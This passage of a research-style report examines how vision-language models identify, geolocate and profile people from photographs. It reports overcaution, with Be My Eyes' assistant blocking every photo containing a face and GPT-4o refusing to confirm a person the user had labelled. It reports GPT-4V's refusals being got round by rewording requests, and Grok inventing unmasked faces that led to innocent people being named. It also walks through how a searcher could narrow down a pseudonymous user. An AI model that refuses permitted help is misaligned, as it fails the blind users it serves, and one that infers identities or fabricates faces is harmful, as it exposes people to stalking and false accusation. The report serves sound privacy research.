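*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) gave newer open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, a harder test: matching colour photographs with infrared or thermal ones. They all still did worse than a recogniser adapted to the task. Few photographs on social media are thermal, so this result is more relevant to security cameras than to pseudonymous accounts.

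The main uncertainty is how well the strongest commercial models compare faces. Dataset licences prevented Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing any. Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 1.5 in *FaceXBench* and found significant room for improvement, but their 5,000 multiple-choice questions covered many face-related tasks, and both models are now old. A late-2026 model could be much better at comparing faces than the ones in the table, and whether it names people may then depend more on its developer's rules than on that ability.

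### What developers allow

OpenAI has treated naming people as a risk since it first offered image input. The tests in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early vision model, covered celebrities, politicians, semi-private people and private people. By 2025 the company was training its reasoning models to refuse requests to identify a person from an image. The system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that both models, and the older o1, passed every ordinary test of these refusals. In adversarial tests, which try to get round the refusal, o3 passed 95% of the time, o4-mini 88% and o1 77%. These scores measure how reliably the models refuse, not how often they would name the right person if they answered.

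OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a broader vision test, which uses several kinds of disallowed requests that combine pictures and text. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test measures safety in general, so its scores cannot be compared with the earlier figures for naming people.

Anthropic has the simplest rule. Its current developer guide, *Vision*, states that Claude cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so. The rule makes no exception for public figures, and the guide gives no failure rate.

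Google allows naming in at least one setting. According to its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, the Gemini features in Google Photos can use the names that users have attached to groups of faces in their own libraries. This helps users find pictures of a daughter or an old friend, but it doesn't identify strangers, because the user has already supplied the name.

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates, according to Digital Trends. It later began work on NameTag. MacRumors (2026) reports that Meta considered letting the glasses identify people the wearer knows through one of its platforms, or strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram, but not everyone. The second option could allow deanonymisation in reverse, because a stranger who saw Tarrick in the street could learn the username of a public account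 on which she shows her face but not her name.

xAI's chatbot Grok has drawn attention for a different act, generating new faces for masked people, which it did at users' request in January 2026.

Refusals are inconsistent, and different models, or the same model on different occasions, may treat similar photographs differently. Models can also refuse tasks that don't involve identifying a stranger. *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, found that GPT-4o sometimes answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person was in a picture, even after the user had supplied a labelled photograph of that person. GPT-4o's responses attributed this to its safety training, which is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not a statement of OpenAI's policy.

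### What open-weight models change

All these rules depend on a company controlling its model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy, block them from using it or fix its weaknesses. Users can also train the model further, which can make it refuse less often or improve a particular skill.

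FaceLLM is a version of the open model InternVL3 trained further on face-related tasks. The training raised its average in the verification tests from 72.10% to 73.99%, a small gain. A searcher who wants to match faces would do much better with a dedicated recogniser, several of which have been publicly available for years. Open weights matter more for the other steps in identifying someone, because a private copy of a model can read badges and captions and compare web pages without a company's filters or records.

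### The cost to blind users

Refusing to name or describe people disadvantages some users much more than others. Be My Eyes, an app for people who are blind or have low vision, began testing an assistant based on GPT-4V in March 2023. OpenAI's system card reports that nearly 200 people took part at first, and that 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September. David Redmond, who used the app, said some testers were getting descriptions of their own children for the first time.

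That September, the assistant stopped blurring faces and began blocking any photograph that contained one. Users were angry. A man wrote on AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple devices, that his wife was standing next to him laughing when the app cited her privacy and refused to describe a beach photograph of her more closely.

Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) sided with the users on describing faces but not on identifying people. The company argued that blind people need to know what faces look like to check their own appearance, follow social media and enjoy family photographs, as sighted people do by looking. It said the blocking resulted from legitimate privacy concerns at OpenAI, and set identification aside because it raised "very complicated legal issues". The assistant was describing faces again the next day.

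This division protects strangers and takes little away from a user who wants to know whether someone is smiling. It doesn't help a blind person who wants to know which colleague has just come in, something a sighted person sees at once. The assistant also doesn't always keep to it. Redmond reports that it once gave him a person's name when he hadn't asked for one. He compares the conflict to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs, and concludes that society has not yet decided whether a blind person's access to faces should likewise outweigh a stranger's objection to having their face analysed.

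A narrower rule could meet much of the need by letting an assistant name people whom the user has labelled, as Google Photos does, and famous people in news pictures, whose names are already public. Naming people the user has labelled gives the user no new names, but naming famous people requires the model to decide who is famous enough, and a mistake could expose a minor streamer or a witness in a widely reported trial. Anthropic's blanket rule avoids that judgement, but it requires the model to refuse to name even a head of state.

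Accessibility can also be used to argue for a much broader product. Android Authority, citing The New York Times, reports that an internal Meta document proposed introducing NameTag at a conference for blind people before offering it more widely, and acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". Meta did not go ahead with the conference launch. A tool that recognises friends would help a blind wearer, but it doesn't need to recognise every stranger with a public Instagram account.

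### The false unmasking of an immigration agent

On 7 January 2026 a masked ICE agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Within hours, people on X were uploading images of him and asking Grok to remove the mask. Grok generated unmasked versions, including a "hyper-realistic" picture of a bare-faced man, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. No authentic video of the shooting showed any agent without a mask.

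Other users treated the pictures as photographs and attached names to them. The people they named had nothing to do with the shooting, and a newspaper had to deny any link with the agent. PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to the claim that the images showed the agent.

The pictures could not have shown him, because the mask hid the lower half of his face. An image generator fills the gap with a nose, mouth and jaw that look plausible beside the visible eyes and skin, based on patterns in the faces it trained on. Many faces would fit equally well, and nothing in the picture shows which is right. An expert quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) warned that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". Gizmodo compared the result to choosing a random photograph from the internet.

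That comparison is slightly too harsh, since the eyes and forehead may still resemble the agent's. But a face matcher could use those features from the original image. The invented half adds no information about him and can lead a search towards strangers with the same jaw. A search without a threshold always returns the nearest face, so it would produce a real person's name, and that person's resemblance to the generated picture would seem to confirm the match.

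Someone who sees only a repost cannot easily tell that half the face is invented. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude cannot determine whether a picture is AI-generated. Bao and colleagues tried two dedicated detectors on their edited photographs, and both performed little better than chance.

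## How models work out where a photograph was taken

A photograph with no face in it can still reveal where it was taken. Even without the woman at the harbour, greyheron's picture would show the boats, the sea wall and perhaps a street sign. A searcher who identified the town from these details would have far fewer people to consider. Phones often store GPS coordinates in a picture's hidden metadata, known as EXIF data, which anyone with the original file can read. Geolocation is the harder task of estimating the location from what the picture shows.

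Investigators were working out where photographs were taken long before computers. Frederick Cook offered a photograph of a summit as proof that he had climbed Denali in 1906, but critics matched it to a different mountain (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, *GeoRC*, 2026). Such work used to take unusual skill or local knowledge. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that widely available AI tools can now do it, and that most people do not know this.

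### Clues in the picture

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a panoramic street photograph from Google Street View and guess where it was taken. Talreja and colleagues asked three leading players to write down their reasoning for 500 scenes. The players most often cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards, followed by vegetation and architecture. One clue was a short bollard with a vertical reflector and a black cap, which is typical of Austria and the former Yugoslavia. A Cyrillic sign in the same picture would make Serbia or North Macedonia more likely than Austria or Slovenia, and a shop name might then identify the town.

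Models mention similar clues. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the clues in three models' explanations into 102 categories. The most common included regional building styles, vegetation, lighting, street signs, licence-plate patterns and rubbish bins. Common clues are not always the most useful. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited building style for 97% of street scenes, but its guesses were closest when it cited a station, a bus stop or text. In one scene, it used the place name "Gambir", a railway company's initials and Indonesia's National Monument in the distance to place the picture near Gambir station in Jakarta.

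Shadows can reveal a photograph's latitude if the searcher knows the date and time. At noon on an equinox, a vertical post one metre high casts a shadow of 1.00 metre at a latitude of 45 degrees and 1.28 metres at 52 degrees. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research that detected 91.5% of falsified photographs by comparing a single shadow with the claimed time and place. General-purpose models seem to rely less on shadows. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that lighting and shadows were among the clues OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned least.

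These rankings depend on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Talreja and colleagues compared models' explanations with the players' and found that models tended to name a country first and then list features that fitted it, some of which were not in the picture. Explanations from small open models were only slightly closer to the players' than explanations from a text model that was given the location but not the picture. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a guess is right.

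### From map cells to general-purpose models

Im2GPS, a system from 2008, estimated where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar pictures in a database of photographs with known coordinates. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* that this approach works well for landmarks but poorly at a worldwide scale, because many places look alike. PlaNet, published in 2016, divided the Earth into cells and used a neural network to pick the most likely one. Large cells give imprecise locations, but small ones may contain too few photographs for the network to learn from.

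PIGEON, another specialised system, was published in 2024, and its creators reported that it beat the best GeoGuessr players. Jay and colleagues note that the creators withheld the trained model and its data because of the risk of misuse. General-purpose vision-language models then acquired much the same skill without special training. Talreja and colleagues judge that these models roughly match the specialised systems, so withholding PIGEON now offers little protection. Specialised systems are still improving. *Pinpoint* (2026) reports a mean error 118 km lower than the previous best on a large street-view test.

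A general-purpose model can also work in steps. In *SpotAgent* (2026), a vision-language model describes the photograph to a second model, which can search the web or request a closer look at part of the image, such as a signboard. The agent in *Thinking with Map* (2026) can also consult maps and satellite images. An agent can therefore check a guess against a map and try another town if a street bends the wrong way, which a system like PlaNet cannot do because it only chooses a cell.

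### Measuring the error

Researchers usually measure a guess by its great-circle error, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. They calculate it with the haversine formula:

d = 2r × arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, λ₁ and λ₂ are the two longitudes, and r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. A guess one degree too far north is 111 km off, and a guess one hundredth of a degree too far north is 1.1 km off.

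Studies then report the share of guesses that fall within set distances of the true location. A guess within 200 km identifies the region, and one within 25 km identifies the city. Researchers often call 1 km "street level", although a circle of that radius in a town contains many streets. California's privacy law treats location data as precise if it places someone within a circle of radius 1,850 feet (about 564 metres), which has an area of about one square kilometre. Picking out a home usually requires accuracy to within a few tens of metres, which these studies rarely measure.

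Averages can hide the guesses that matter most. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km. Half the guesses were within about 9 km, but a few missed by thousands of kilometres and pulled up the mean. Neither figure reveals that 26% of the guesses were within 1 km. (The share was 58% within 25 km and 79% within 200 km.)

Zhang and Cheng found a similar split between very good and very bad guesses, and suggested that it comes from the clues. A model that recognises Spanish colonial architecture may guess Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but is unlikely to choose a random spot 200 km from one of them.

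### Easy and hard pictures

Jay and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries, each facing a random direction. Four of the models had a median error below 300 km. The best, OpenAI's o1, had a median error of 183 km and named the right country for 85% of the images but the right city for only 14%.

Zhang and Cheng also tested o1, which came within 1 km of the true location for 26 of 38 pictures. Their pictures were panoramas showing all four directions, taken in and around the world's largest cities. On their full sample of 300 panoramas, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km for 49% and within 25 km for 82%. The choice of pictures can thus matter more than the choice of model, and a photograph on a pseudonymous account shows only one direction.

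Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four collections of images, after removing the metadata. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best. It came within 1 km of the true location for 61% of images in a collection meant to resemble social media posts, and for 19% of 3,000 varied pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It came within 100 km for only 12% of street views from around the world.

About 85% of the images in the social media collection contained text, so the 61% partly measures how well GPT-4.1 reads signs. The collection has 1,000 images, but all 25 models' scores on it are whole percentages, which suggests that the scores come from only about 100 of them. If so, the 61% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

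These differences may explain a disagreement about how serious the risk is. A researcher quoted by Georgia Tech recalled that OpenAI had dismissed the concern, claiming its model could recognise little beyond "a city or famous monument". The results for pictures with readable signs contradict that claim, but the results for ordinary roads are much closer to it.

### Selfies and photographs of homes

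Luo and colleagues tested models on the kind of pictures that people might regret posting. They took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, posing for selfies and other scenes near homes and in public. They compared 13 models with 268 non-experts, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

OpenAI's o3 placed 14.7% of the photographs within 564 metres of where they were taken, compared with 6.0% for the non-experts. GPT-5 reached 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. When GPT-5 could give three guesses, at least one was within that distance for 22.0% of the photographs. The non-experts' median error was 37 km, while o3's was 5.5 km on the 81% of photographs for which it gave a usable answer.

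Homes were harder to locate than public places. On average, the share of guesses within 564 metres was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of private spaces than for pictures of a person in public. It was about three points lower again when a person appeared in the private space. Pictures that showed the surroundings only in a reflection were the hardest to locate, with 3.5% of guesses within that distance.

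The researchers deliberately included features such as house numbers and licence plates, so the results may overstate the risk from an average selfie. California is also heavily photographed and has many English signs. The comparison with non-experts is still informative because both groups saw the same kind of pictures. An ordinary person with o3 could precisely locate more than twice as many pictures as one without it.

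GPT-4o gave a usable location for only 13% of the photographs, but nearly half of those locations were within 564 metres of the correct place, so a model that rarely answers can still be dangerous. Its median error of 400 metres looks far better than o3's only because it excludes the photographs that GPT-4o did not attempt.

### Results for 2026 models

Zhang and Wang tested Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, among others, on pictures from 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks. Without a location hint, Claude named a place within 1 km of the correct location for roughly 55% of sites and Gemini for roughly 65%, if each site counts equally. The sites were in busy, walkable parts of tourist cities, and a reviewer had removed pictures in which nothing identified the location, so the rates would be lower for a back garden or a mudflat.

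Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, let 23 models look and move around in Street View scenes, including 42 from GeoGuessr world finals. The game's score falls with distance from a maximum of 5,000 points:

score = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492), where d is the error in kilometres

Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the models, with an average of 4,352 points, the score it would get if every guess were 207 km off. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. The players had only a minute but could use a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. The score is a poor guide to privacy risk, because a guess that is 25 km off scores only 80 points less than one that is 1 km off.

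Another part of the test is more relevant to finding someone. The five models that were best at naming places answered 81% to 89% of the country questions correctly, but only 27% to 45% of the street questions. There were only 11 street questions, so each model got three to five right. Claude Fable 5 tied for the best overall score at naming places but did poorly in the championship rounds, partly because it ran out of steps in 15 of the 42. Newer models may do better on both tests.

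Models locate photographs far more accurately than ordinary people, but experts still have a small lead. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km while exploring street scenes, compared with 996 km for the human reference. The eight volunteers in the study by Jay and colleagues, who had little or no GeoGuessr experience, had a median error of more than 3,700 km. The three expert players tested by Talreja and colleagues named the right country for 90%, 97% and 97% of scenes, and the best model did so for 91%. Few stalkers are expert players, so the comparison with ordinary people matters more here.

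### What captions and hints add

People usually post pictures with some text. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested ten models on 1,080 scenes from South Korea, first without captions and then with two kinds of caption. One kind described everyday activities, and the other revealed the place or somewhere nearby. The researchers used o3 to write the captions, and native speakers mistook 76 of a sample of 120 for human writing.

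With pictures alone, o3 came within 1 km of the right location 9.9% of the time. This rose to 13.9% with everyday captions and 46.5% with revealing ones. But everyday captions lowered GPT-4o's rate from 7.6% to 5.8%. Much of the gain from revealing captions came from models reading the location in the caption. Even so, no model placed more than 9.2% of the pictures within 100 metres, so models that found the neighbourhood seldom identified the building.

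Zhang and Wang examined vaguer hints, in which the user truthfully says they took the photo near a named place. When that place was 0.5 to 1.5 km from the true location, the hint raised the share of answers within 1 km of the true location by 19 percentage points for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 5 points for Claude Opus 5. It lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's share by 4 points. When the photo held few clues to its location, models often just repeated the hint, and the typical answer was as far from the true location as the named place was.

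Models can mislead a searcher who already suspects someone. Tarrick's former partner knows her town and might ask a model whether greyheron took a picture near her flat. Zhang and Wang tested five models on a similar task, asking whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a named place. None could reliably tell the right place from one a street or two away. When they wrongly confirmed a location, they reported at least 80% confidence in 84% of cases. Her former partner could therefore get a confident but wrong confirmation that a stranger's photograph was taken near her flat.

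### Whether zooming and searching help

Agents do not always locate a photograph more accurately than a model that looks at it once. But when Jay and colleagues let models turn the camera in Street View and guess five times, the mean error fell by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A searcher can't turn the camera in someone's holiday photograph, although several pictures from the same spot might serve the same purpose.

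GPT-4o located photographs less accurately when given results from Google Lens, an image search tool. Its mean error rose from 793 to 1,470 km, and the share of countries it named correctly fell from 80% to under 4%. The drop in country accuracy is suspicious, because the median error was still only 368 km, and a model that close should often get the country right. The researchers suggest that irrelevant results misled the model, but the scoring may also have missed some correct answers because of how they were recorded.

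The agent in *GEO-Detective* by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) first estimates how hard a picture is to locate. It can then look for similar images, isolate revealing parts of the scene or draw on what worked for earlier pictures. The researchers compared it with plain o3 on 1,000 Flickr photographs. On difficult ones, the agent named the right country 40.1% of the time and the right city 11.7% of the time, compared with 35.5% and 9.7% for o3. On moderately difficult ones, it was slightly worse than o3.

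The agent gained partly by guessing more often. On difficult pictures, o3 answered "unknown" 46% of the time and the agent 23%. When they named a country, o3 was right about 65% of the time and the agent about 52%, but the agent identified more countries correctly overall.

Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. Web search raised the championship scores of seven of the 13 models, but it helped only four on locations chosen by the researchers. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score with web search because it no longer declined to guess. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in every championship round with web search because it used up its steps on searching. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher when it couldn't move than when it could, which suggests that one good view is often enough for a strong model.

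### What could distort the results

Models may have trained on the pictures used to test them. Jay and colleagues consider this very unlikely for any single view, since Street View contains billions of images, but a model could still have learned a street from a neighbouring view. *Pinpoint* was tested on a collection in which every test image was taken at least 1 km from the training images, which prevents this for a specialised system. Nobody outside the companies can apply this rule to a commercial model whose training data is secret.

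Mao and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the championship rounds, which had been broadcast. They found none, and 19 of the 23 models scored higher on the researchers' own set of locations. But both sets came from Street View, so the comparison can't rule out that models had already seen images of those streets. The California photographs are better evidence because Luo and colleagues took them for their study.

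Street View also contains clues that personal photographs lack. Expert players sometimes recognise a country from the camera quality or the Street View car. But Google blurs licence plates, which may be legible in a personal photograph.

Famous landmarks can inflate scores as well. When Zhang and Wang first automated their choice of sites, the program picked landmarks such as the Brandenburg Gate because it went through candidates in order of fame. They fixed this by shuffling the list. They also found that an answer of just "Paris" counted as correct at one site because the city's official centre point was only 761 metres away. This error had raised the site's score by 21 points.

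Metadata left in the image files probably did not explain the California results. Luo and colleagues kept the GPS coordinates, but a model that could read them would have been right nearly every time, rather than in one case out of six. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues altered the metadata of their test pictures, o3 named the right city exactly as often as before.

Models are also biased towards places that are well known or often photographed. Wang and colleagues found that models were most accurate in Seoul and often placed pictures from other Korean cities there. When a model answers "Seoul", it is therefore less likely to be right than its high accuracy for Seoul suggests. Street View covers little of mainland China, and much less of Russia and Africa than of Europe, so most of these tests provide little evidence about people who live in the places it covers poorly.

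### From a location to a person

Knowing where a photograph was taken helps to identify someone because it leaves fewer candidates. Suppose a searcher knows that tidepool is a pharmacist, as is one resident in 1,000, and that greyheron, who seems to be the same person, took a photograph close to home. The table shows how many pharmacists would live within each distance of the estimated location, using invented but plausible population densities.

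| Radius | Area (km²) | Residents per km² | Residents | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 125,700 | 200 | 25 million | 25,000 |
| 25 km | 1,960 | 500 | 980,000 | 980 |
| 1 km | 3.14 | 4,000 | 12,600 | 13 |
| 564 m | 1.00 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 4,000 | 126 | 0.1 |

Narrowing the radius from 25 km to 1 km cuts the list from 980 names to 13, which a searcher could check by hand. If population density stays the same, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the people, which provides two bits of identifying information. Within a 100-metre radius, Tarrick would probably be the only pharmacist.

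A wrong location harms the search more than a vague one because it removes the right person from the pool. If the searcher used Gemini 3 Flash and kept only the pharmacists within 25 km of its guess, Tarrick would be missing from the list about 40% of the time, based on the accuracy reported in *Not Where You Think*. Even a perfect location would point to the wrong town if the photograph came from a day trip.

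Several photographs can solve both problems. Suppose greyheron posts ten pictures from the same neighbourhood over a winter, and a model has a 26% chance of placing each one within 1 km. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two guesses are that accurate is about 77%. The accurate guesses would cluster while the others scattered, so the searcher could tell which to trust without already knowing the location.

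Repeated places also reveal a routine. Weekday pictures taken from the sea wall before eight in the morning suggest that greyheron lives nearby. Pictures from a path beside a hospital, always taken around the end of a shift, suggest that greyheron works there. Sunday pictures from a marsh 20 km away reveal little about home or work. The searcher now has a likely home area and workplace, a combination few people share, and the hospital's staff page lists its pharmacists by name. A few places and times can single someone out, as the phone records showed, but people often post photographs days after taking them, which makes the times less certain.

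However, the errors may not be independent. Ten pictures of one sea wall share the same clues, so a model that mistakes the wall for one in another town may do so every time. Repeated mistakes like this, or a bias towards large cities, can produce a tight cluster of wrong guesses that could be mistaken for the area where the person lives.

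## What models infer about people from their photographs

A photograph can reveal personal facts about the person who took it, as well as where they took it. Suppose Tarrick, posting as greyheron, shares a picture of her desk to ask other birdwatchers about a telescope. It shows a drug reference book, a lanyard, two mugs and a harbour seen from an upper floor. She is not in the picture, but a viewer might guess that she works in health care, lives with someone and can afford a flat by the sea. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for estimating facts, such as age, income or occupation, that a person has not stated.

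Some of these guesses are much better than others. The book is good evidence about her job, because few people outside health care own one. The second mug is poor evidence of a partner, since a friend may have visited or she may not have washed up. A vision-language model learns associations like these from huge numbers of pictures and texts, so it needs no special training to apply them. It may also recognise details a casual viewer would miss, such as a small college's badge on a sweatshirt.

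### From comments to bedrooms

The method began with text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled the writers' age, sex, income, relationship status and other attributes by hand. They then had language models infer the same attributes from the comments. In one example, GPT-4 identified Melbourne from a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particularly associated with the city. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time overall, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

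Three of the same researchers then helped to extend the method to pictures in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024). The team collected photographs from nearly 50 Reddit forums about subjects such as desks, bedrooms, houseplants and pets. They labelled each picture with whatever they could infer about the person who had posted it, using a search engine if necessary. They then read that person's last 100 comments and discarded any label that the comments contradicted. Fewer than one in ten of the 554 remaining labels came from a picture showing any part of a person.

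The table gives the percentage of labels that three of the seven models matched. The totals also include two location attributes.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA (open) | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5 | 80.5 | 52.3 |
| Education | 36 | 77.8 | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Age | 82 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 56.1 |
| Relationship status | 26 | 69.2 | 61.5 | 26.9 |
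| Income | 82 | 46.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| All, including location | 554 | 77.6 | 66.4 | 60.8 |

The scoring was fairly lenient. An age range counted as correct if it overlapped the label by more than half, and for relationship status a model only had to tell whether the person had a partner. Gemini Pro did badly at inferring sex mainly because it often answered that nobody could tell from a picture without a person in it, which the test scored as a mistake. GPT-4V matched 76.4% of the labels even when no part of a person was visible.

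Refusals protected people only against the simplest requests. When the researchers asked GPT-4V a plain question, it refused 54.5% of the time and matched 20.6% of the labels. After they reworded the request, it refused 1.2% of the time and matched 76.0%. If refusals were counted as wrong answers, GPT-4V was right in about 45% of the cases where it answered the plain question, so the rewording also improved its answers. CogAgent-VQA, which anyone can download, had few safeguards.

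The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the pictures, worth roughly $1,400 at their university's rates. GPT-4V processed the same pictures in five minutes for $12.

### People who fit the pattern

The researchers labelled only what they could reliably guess from each picture themselves, so the 77.6% is not the share of facts that GPT-4V could infer from an ordinary photograph.

The test also leaves out many people whose rooms don't fit stereotypes. Suppose a man posts a picture of his bedroom, which has pink curtains and fairy lights. The researchers might label him a woman, find a comment where he says he is a man, and discard the label. A model would probably make the same mistake, but the test would not count it. If his comments did not mention his sex, the wrong label would stay, and a model with the same stereotype would be marked correct. Two of the forums were about women's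 and men's living spaces, where people may be more likely to post rooms that fit the stereotype for their sex.

*DAIQ* (2025) isolates stereotypes in language models by asking them to infer a writer's demographic group from questions that contain no clue to it. The models should abstain, because any guess must come from an assumption about who asks that sort of question.

### Guessing the commonest answer

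A model can also score well without inferring anything about individuals. Suppose a forum has 80 men and 20 women. A program that always answers "man" scores 80% but mislabels every woman. A second program uses their photographs and correctly labels 75% of each group. It scores lower, at 75%, but is far more useful to someone looking for Tarrick. It labels 35 people as women, 15 of them correctly, so women make up 43% of its list, compared with 20% of the forum.

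A fair baseline is therefore the score for always giving the most common answer among the people in the test, which can be much higher than the score for random guessing. Tömekçe and colleagues report no such baseline. GPT-4V's score of 94.5% for sex would almost certainly exceed it, but its 46.3% for income might not, because nearly half the labels could have been in a single one of the five income bands.

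*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models could infer about people wearing cameras from their own videos, which do not show their faces. The best model without extra training put 79.64% of the videos in the right age group (young, middle-aged or senior). That is well above the 33% expected from random guessing, but only 0.16 percentage points above the study's "prior" baseline of 79.48%, which is apparently the score for always naming the most common group.

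Three other programs, which the researchers had trained on similar videos, all scored 79.73% for age. On a second collection of videos, all three scored 29.70%. They probably chose the same age group every time, and that group was probably much rarer in the second collection. The results for sex are more convincing, with a best score of 73.15% against a baseline of 60.74%.

Another safeguard is to use a score that a constant answer cannot inflate. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to infer facts about Australians from the adverts they saw online. Always answering "employed full-time" is right for 56.71% of them. The F1 score combines precision and recall for each possible answer. Averaged over all the answers, it is only 24.13% for this constant answer, which never identifies a part-time worker or an unemployed person. Gemini named the right age group for 41.18% of people,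 about twice the 20.84% for always choosing the most common group. On average, its guesses were less than one age group off.

The baseline should also have the same background information as the model. *When Ads Become Profiles* takes its baselines from the Australian census, so it tells Gemini that the people are Australian. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) raised a similar problem with attacks that try to extract personal facts from models trained on tables of records. Predicting the missing fact from a person's other details worked better than three published attacks. Similarly, anyone who knows that greyheron is a pharmacist can estimate her income without seeing her desk.

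### Albums, videos and phone screens

Most accounts contain more than one picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, asked 251 volunteers for ten photographs each and for accurate information about 12 attributes, including age, income, health and personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.2% with five photographs per person and 79.7% with ten. An agent that examined the pictures singly and in groups of three, then looked again for missing facts, raised the score to 90.5%. Human volunteers, who could search the web, scored 75.5% and took more than three times as long.

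These scores are hard to compare with the Reddit results, because guesses about most attributes could earn partial credit, such as when a guess was one income band too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself judged how close the answers were for age, region, occupation and personality type. The volunteers also chose photographs that hinted at the answers, and some replaced their own with similar public pictures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed too many people in the higher social and economic groups, perhaps because people photograph holidays and restaurant meals more often than routine expenses.

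*MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 36 attributes and concludes that the main danger is their ability to reason about clues and connect them across pictures, not their ability to recognise each clue. This would explain why extra photographs help so much. For example, a lanyard in one picture and a night bus in another suggest shift work at a hospital, which neither suggests alone.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented more than 500 social media users for *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* to avoid using real people. Language models wrote the users' profiles and posts, and an image generator made their photographs. Adding the pictures to the text raised one model's score for describing a user's appearance from 1.28 to 33.93 out of 100, and Gemini scored 99.82 for inferring users' sex. High scores on invented people may partly reflect stereotypes that the models share. For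 example, the generator may draw a nurse as a woman because its training pictures showed nurses as women, and another model may guess "woman" for the same reason.

Real videos gave less impressive results. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, and compared several models with 60 human guessers. The study calls the models' ability superhuman, but its accuracy figures leave out every video for which a model answered "unknown". The table gives percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw 15 frames from each video, recalculated to include those cases.

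| Attribute | Gemini: right when it answered | Gemini: declined | Gemini: right overall | People: right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 78.1 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 67.1 |
| Age | 72.8 | 34.2 | 48.0 | 55.7 |
| Occupation | 68.3 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 29.9 |
| Income | 58.1 | 71.0 | 16.8 | 22.8 |

Gemini identified no more occupations than people did, but it made far fewer wrong guesses. A searcher would probably prefer that, since an "unknown" does less harm than a false lead. The percentages are rough because they may come from very small counts, such as 28 correct occupations out of 41 answers. Qwen-VL-Plus, which seldom declined to answer, did slightly better than people on occupation (32% of all videos) and income (25%) but much worse on age.

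The human guessers also relied on stereotypes. They guessed that 16% of the people worked in marketing or sales, when under 2% did. They were right about marital status 47.6% of the time, but would have been right 51.6% of the time by answering "single" for everyone.

The models' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their answers. One model cited mobile phones as important evidence of where people lived, but its accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the researchers hid the phones. Hiding televisions, by contrast, lowered its accuracy on income by 5 points. In another case, a model inferred that a videographer was a woman partly from slow camera movements over stone railings and reflections in water. Zhang and colleagues present this as a subtle use of motion, but it is also a stereotype about how women film. The models' stated confidence was unreliable too. It tracked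 accuracy well for Gemini on sampled frames, but one Qwen model tended to report higher confidence about occupations when it was wrong.

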